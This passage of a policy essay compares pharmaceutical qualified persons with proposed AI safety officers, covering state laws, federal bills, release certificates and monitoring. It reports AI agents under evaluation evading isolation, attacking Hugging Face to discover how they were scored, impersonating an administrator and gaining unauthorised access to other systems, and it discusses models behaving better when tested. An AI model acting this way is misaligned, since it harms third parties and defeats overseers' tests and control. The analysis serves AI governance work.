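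New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The clause set no qualifications for these staff and gave them no power to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, which has no such clause. The act is due to apply from January 2027, and fines for violations fall on the developer.

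Three US states had enacted laws on safety frameworks by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The third is Illinois, where the bill was SB 315. In a policy blueprint reproduced in Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI treats the Illinois law as sharing requirements with the other two. All three laws are built around a document that the developer publishes.

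### The White House accord and the federal bills

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

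As Reuters describes them, these commitments call for teams and auditors. A company could comply without telling the government who on the team, if anyone, has the authority to object to a release. The January standards could fill this gap, for example by requiring each team to have a head who reports to the board. But the accord is voluntary, so even a detailed standard would not by itself make that person legally liable.

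Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so the power to stop a release would be outside the company. In Transformer's account, their main provisions set out what developers and the government must do.

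The FRONTIER Act could still affect safety officers indirectly. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) provides for licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks and their governance policies and practices. An assessor could ask whether a safety officer had ever refused to approve a model and what happened next. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the assessor might have no rule about officers to apply.

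The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that approves each model can question the company itself, so it has less need of an officer's signature. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. An evaluator who works at the company might notice pressure on a safety officer that an occasional inspector would miss.

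The companies' proposals also differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, a government body would evaluate models before release but could not block them. In the same month, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as Khan notes.

### Proposals to name or sue individuals

In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggested a law requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that identified a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for compliance and implementation. The developer would also have to confirm that it had put the framework into practice before it deployed a model.

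Despite the similar title, the proposal would not extend to AI the American doctrine under which courts convicted the executives Dotterweich and Park. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to fix them, but the proposal specifies no penalty for the officer. The company, rather than the officer, would certify compliance. A public document would name the officer, who would need no qualifications and would gain no power to withhold the certificate.

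ARI proposed something similar for federal law in August 2026. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework, and would file the framework with a federal regulator. The filing requirement makes this proposal slightly closer to the QPPV. Senior federal officials would have the emergency power to halt a model, but their orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A standing federal team would also examine each developer's safety practices, an arrangement modelled on the supervision of the largest American banks.

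The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, takes a different approach in two model bills for American states. Neither bill requires a company to name anyone, but one could make some individuals pay for harm.

That bill is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. A frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm from its model even if it had taken all reasonable care. Such harm includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage to property within a year. The definition of a developer includes a person who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. It excludes passive investors, and board members who do not exercise that authority. The exclusion of individual board members suggests that the definition could otherwise cover individuals.

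A safety officer who jointly decides whether to release models might therefore be personally liable, while one who only gives advice probably would not be. A court would have to decide whether approving releases amounted to control of the company. If the court decided that it did, a cautious candidate might take the job only if it came without the power to approve releases, leaving the company with a weaker officer.

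The bill would also cancel any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. The company is itself a developer, so it could still promise to pay its officer's share. Read literally, the clause might cancel an insurance policy that covered the officer, because an insurer is not a developer.

The second bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) defines "person" to include any individual, but "manufacturer" keeps its meaning under each state's product liability law, as supplemented by the bill. The summary places responsibility on the companies behind a model, and an injured person would normally sue the company, as a patient harmed by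 a medicine would.

### The roles beside the QP and QPPV

The table compares these posts and texts with the two pharmaceutical roles. A company can abolish a post that exists only in its own policy by changing that policy, so the post's powers are less secure than those set by statute.

| Role or text | Named to a regulator | Qualifications set by law | Power to block | Protected position | Personal sanction |
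|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP | Yes | Degree and practical experience | Yes, each batch | None in the EU directive | Suspension possible; national law may add more |
| QPPV | Yes | Adequate knowledge, which the company assesses | No | None in the EU directive | None in the EU directive; national law may add one |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not under the company's policy | None | Approves jointly with the chief executive; no rule for a disagreement | Company promise to protect staff who report breaches | None in the policy |
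| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not under the company's framework | None | No; leadership can reject its advice | None specific to its members | None in the framework |
| EU AI Act: authorised representative | Yes; may be a company | None | No, but must resign and inform the AI Office of a suspected breach | General whistleblower protection | Fines for model developers only |
| EU code of practice: executive who monitors risk | Role described to the AI Office | None | No | Must be separate from research and product development | None |
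| California's SB 53 | No | None | No | Safety staff who report serious dangers | None; the company pays |
| New York's RAISE Act | Senior staff designated in the 2025 version | None | No | None specific to those staff | None; the company pays |
| White House accord | Teams and auditors, no individual | None | None reported | None reported | None; the accord is voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not a main provision | Not a main provision | Government could block models | Not a main provision | Main provisions concern companies |
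| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Named in a public document | None | No | Whistleblower protection for employees | None specified |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes, in a framework filed with the regulator | None specified | Federal officials, for a limited time | Whistleblower protection | None specified for the officer |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | No | None | No | None | Possible liability for people who control model development or release |

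## Whether a qualified person could work at an AI developer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases under rules that the company can rewrite, and no AI law makes the officer's refusal binding. Legislators could create a stronger post by adapting either pharmaceutical role. A release officer, modelled on the QP, would certify a model before the public could use it. A monitoring officer, modelled on the QPPV, would run the company's system for detecting and reporting harm.

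The pharmaceutical roles are workable because there is a written standard, a clearly defined batch or system to be responsible for, access to records, a supply of qualified people, and a regulator that can withdraw the company's licence. AI developers are closer to meeting these conditions for monitoring than for release.

### Proposals to borrow from medicines law

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would need its approval before distributing certain complex and dangerous algorithms, and would have to show that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt doubted that courts could deal adequately with harm after it occurred, because what such algorithms will do is hard to predict and responsibility for it is hard to establish. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist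 Gary Marcus asked US senators for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed AI systems widely.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against any central government regulator. He thinks one would adapt too slowly, and estimates that a costly AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. An agency that took a year to review each model would often be judging models that competitors had already overtaken.

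Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. A private body that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against these bodies competing by lowering their standards.

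Tutt's agency resembles the regulator that authorises a medicine, whereas a QP has the narrower job of checking each batch against an existing authorisation. Putting a certifying officer inside an AI developer is therefore a separate idea from licensing its models. Two batches of tablets can differ because a timer failed, but two copies of a model file are identical, so most of the danger lies in the model's design and in how the company sets it up. The discussion below of how a certifying officer would fare is analysis, not a published proposal.

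### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies. A developer would come under the rules once it spent a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, whatever the features of its individual models.

Their main example of the alternative is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, almost certainly fell below the limit yet outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. It had learned to reason before answering, and such models do better when they have more time to think. A limit based on training alone doesn't account for this improvement, or for what a model can do with the other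 software that a company connects to it.

The model a qualified person would certify keeps changing. According to Ball, developers update their models almost weekly, and a future model might learn continuously while people use it. A rule for the whole company would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it could cover work not tied to a particular model, such as guarding against an employee who sabotages safety systems. Similarly, in a June progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

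Ball and Ramakrishnan make a strong case for who should come under the law, but they deliberately take no position on the detailed duties and accept that some rules may still concern models. Even a company with excellent procedures can release a bad model. Medicines law deals with this problem by requiring a licence for the manufacturer and a certificate for each batch. A law on AI could do the same, provided it defined what a release was.

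### How the two jobs compare

| Condition | Release officer | Monitoring officer |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Partly met: companies write their own frameworks, and there is no settled test for some risks | Could be met: a law can define incidents and deadlines |
| Distinct unit | Met only if the law defines a release | Met: the company's monitoring system |
| Access to records | Good inside the company, if the law guarantees it | Good for models on the company's servers, poor for models that others download |
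| Qualified people | Few, and many have a financial interest in a developer | More, including security and incident specialists |
| Regulator able to withdraw a licence | Not met: developers generally need no licence | Not met, although a regulator could still act on the officer's reports |

The release officer's largest problem is the written standard. A QP applies limits that a regulator approved before the factory made the batch, while a release officer would apply limits written by their employer. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of auditing and verification is less developed than talk of it suggests. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

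A QP can test whether a tablet dissolves too slowly, but experts can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, even a written one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger of AI taking over research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An officer who had certified that the models were below that threshold would have signed a statement that a well-informed outsider thought might be false.

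Defining the unit to be certified is easier. The law could define a release as a particular model file with its standing instructions, safety filters, connected tools and maximum thinking time. Engineers can identify the file by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The officer could approve a range of minor changes in advance, and any change outside that range would need a new certificate.

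A release officer would have better access to records than most outsiders. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company shared a lot of unpublished material. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Medicines inspectors deal with the same problem by reading confidential production records without publishing them. An AI regulator with similar powers could check what the officer had relied on. The records might still be hard to interpret, as METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

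Both officers are weaker because AI developers have no licence to lose, and this affects the release officer more. A drug company that ignores its QP can lose its right to manufacture. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses, but the Act does not require an officer's signature before a release.

### A hypothetical release certificate

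In this invented example, a company wants to offer a new model through a public app and a service for businesses, and the law requires its release officer to sign a certificate.

| Statement in the certificate | What the officer checks | Can the officer sign? |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the same model that it will release | The hash of the tested file, its instructions, filters and tools | Yes, if everything matches |
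| The company ran every test its safety framework requires and kept all the results | Test logs, including failed and repeated runs | Yes |
| The filters block at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions | A result of 1,930 out of 2,000, or 96.5% | Yes |
| The safeguards match the framework on every route by which customers reach the model | Test questions sent through each route | Yes, for the day of the check |
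| Outside reviewers have seen the risk assessment, and the company has attached their objections | The reviewers' signed comments | Yes |
| The model has no harmful aims that its developer did not intend | No accepted test exists | No |
| Nobody will use the model to cause a catastrophe | This depends on future users and defences | No |

The company finishes testing on Monday. On Thursday its engineers train the model a little more, because it has been refusing harmless questions about cooking. The hash changes, so the first statement is now false. The chief executive calls the change trivial and wants to release the model on Friday.

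The officer can insist on repeating the tests or let the company release Monday's version. The change is probably harmless, but further training can alter a model in ways its engineers did not intend. A rule like the one in Annex 16 for unexpected deviations would not help the chief executive, because the engineers made this change on purpose.

The officer's staff then send test questions through all 14 routes to the model and find that one, used by business customers, bypasses the biology filter. The 96.5% result is still accurate, but the safeguards do not match the framework, so the officer must withhold the certificate until engineers fix the route.

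Faults of this kind can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. A release certificate signed in good faith on the first day would have done little to protect customers in the following months, so someone would have to repeat the check while the model was in use.

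The officer would also have to judge whether the tests supported the company's conclusion. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. In such a case, a release officer who believed the model was safe could still properly withhold a certificate until the company improved the file.

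### Misalignment cannot be certified

The sixth statement in the certificate concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A company can test for it by giving the model thousands of chances to misbehave. Even if the model never misbehaves, the test only sets an upper limit on how often it might.

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is

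(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly 3/*n* as the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%. A model that then carried out a million tasks could misbehave about 300 times without contradicting the test results, and one of those times might be serious.

Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Cotra adds that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Running ten times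 as many tests would not remove that doubt.

The most direct outside evidence is METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because of the limits of the models' capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

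The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A longer investigation might have reduced some of their doubts. But although the reviewers agreed with the company's overall answer, they did not think the company had ruled out misalignment, so one of its officers could hardly have sworn that there was none.

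Their main reason for accepting the low estimate will also weaken as models improve. An officer might truthfully certify this year that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe by itself, but that would not justify certifying a more capable successor, even one trained in the same way.

The officer could sign a more modest statement that specialists looked for misalignment using listed methods, found certain problems, and consider the remaining risk low. This would be useful to a regulator, but the public might read it as a guarantee.

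### Harm during testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

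Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other cases involving OpenAI agents under evaluation. Some agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

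A certificate that the law required only at release would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was running a test and a release officer would have had nothing to sign yet. The harm came from the kind of testing that the certificate's second statement depends on.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and left it connected. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

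Internal use creates a related gap. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model overall only inside the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that developers may speed up research by using their best systems internally for long periods, where regulators cannot see them. A law that applied only to public releases would also give a company a reason to delay releasing a model.

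Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable aim while methods are changing quickly, but an officer cannot certify compliance with a rule the company has not written.

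Medicines law partly addresses this problem, because a QP must also certify medicines for clinical trials before any volunteer takes them. An AI law could require a certificate before a dangerous test and before wide internal use. The test certificate would be short. In it, someone other than the engineer who built the test would confirm that the network was isolated, that staff were monitoring the agents, and that a named person could stop the test at any hour.

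This would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, because a check of the internet connection should have found the misconfiguration. It is less clear that it would have stopped OpenAI's agents, because an officer would have had to foresee how supposedly isolated agents might communicate, which the test's designers had failed to do. Live monitoring might still have shortened the attack, which lasted for days.

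### A monitoring officer

A monitoring officer's job would be to find out what models were doing, report serious incidents and press the company to act. The officer would not have to prove that a model was safe. The law could define a valid report much as the medicines rules do, by requiring only an affected person or system, a reporter, an identified model and a suspected harmful action. A report would be valid even if nobody had yet proved why the model acted as it did.

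An AI developer can also see more than a drug company. A company that makes blood-pressure tablets learns about liver damage only if a patient or doctor reports it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have a complete transcript of the harmful act. But when other people download the model and run it themselves, monitoring its use is often impossible, as Ball notes.

The volume of records is a serious difficulty, as Anthropic found when it searched for intrusions. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

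More than six months passed between the fourth incident and its discovery. A 15-day reporting limit like the one in medicines would not have shortened that delay, since the 15 days start only when someone at the company knows about the case. A monitoring officer would therefore need a separate duty to search for incidents and to report regularly how many planted incidents the search missed. Because one Claude model was reviewing records of what other Claude models had done, the officer should also have people, or a different developer's model, check a sample.

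Regulators would have to check the officer's work. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A file like the pharmacovigilance system master file would let a regulator see faults that a developer had reasons not to publish.

A monitoring officer with only a QPPV's powers might act too slowly, since hundreds of agents can do a lot of damage in a weekend. The officer should therefore be able to pause a test or an internal deployment for perhaps 72 hours while management and the regulator decide what to do. A short pause in a test would usually do far less harm than withdrawing a medicine that patients need. The officer should probably need the regulator's agreement to pause a public service, since hospitals or emergency services might rely on it.

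### Objections to personal accountability

An officer with a legal duty and little control could become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. The factory pharmacist in the Vepeside case was in a similar position in relation to his superiors. A release officer would sign for tests that other people designed and that software often ran, and executives could blame the officer if something went wrong.

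The law can reduce this risk by matching liability to control. It could make the officer liable for statements that he or she was able to check, and executives liable for the budget and for any decision to overrule the officer. British banks already have to put such a division of responsibility in writing. This approach works for a false statement about which model the company tested. It fails if the law makes an officer guarantee that a model is not misaligned, because nobody can check that.

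Personal liability might also encourage silence or excessive caution. Officers who fear punishment may avoid asking awkward questions, or may refuse every doubtful release if approving one brings them only risk. Punishing concealment much more heavily than honest mistakes would help, as would protecting officers who report problems.

However, companies can keep quiet even when nobody is personally liable. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the agents on the old wiki for many months before the incident became public. Some of those agents had impersonated the site's administrator. An officer with a legal deadline would have had a personal reason to report the case and grounds to refuse any manager who wanted to wait. Excessive caution is harder to prevent, because so many decisions about AI depend on judgement. Fixed limits for some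 of those decisions would give officers less reason to refuse everything.

Another objection is that the company's own liability is enough. Developers have far more money than any employee, and courts can already hold them to a standard of care. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. They argue that a court might likewise expect a developer to follow a voluntary AI safety standard even if its competitors did not.

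But they also argue that secrecy around AI development makes liability hard to establish after harm. A signed certificate and the file behind it would give a court better evidence of what the company knew. An officer with the power to stop a dangerous test could also prevent harm that a lawsuit could only address afterwards. How much this would add to company liability is uncertain, as it is for QPs.

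Perhaps few people would take the job, but the system would not need many. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies working at the frontier in the United States. Ten companies with one officer and two deputies each would need 30 people. Most of the British financial firms surveyed had no trouble filling their senior posts.

Independence is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of candidates. Many people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them and own shares in those companies. A law could require officers to give up their shares, and officers could come from evaluation groups, government institutes and computer security. Candidates could face an oral examination on realistic cases, as British QPs do. They would have to renew the qualification often, since knowledge of how to test a model may be out of date within a year or two.

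The last objection is that any sanction on an individual, such as a fine or a lifetime ban, is trivial next to the largest possible harms. Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay, and where American law caps the industry's liability.

However, a deterrent does not have to be as large as the harm. Under the simple model of personal liability, the expected sanction has to exceed what the officer gains by signing. That gain may be very large if the officer owns shares, which is another reason to pay officers a fixed salary. The sanction also has to be likely. An officer who thinks a catastrophe is improbable will not be much deterred by a punishment that only follows a catastrophe, so regulators would need to punish false certificates that had harmed nobody, as the French pharmacists' order did in the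 Vepeside case.
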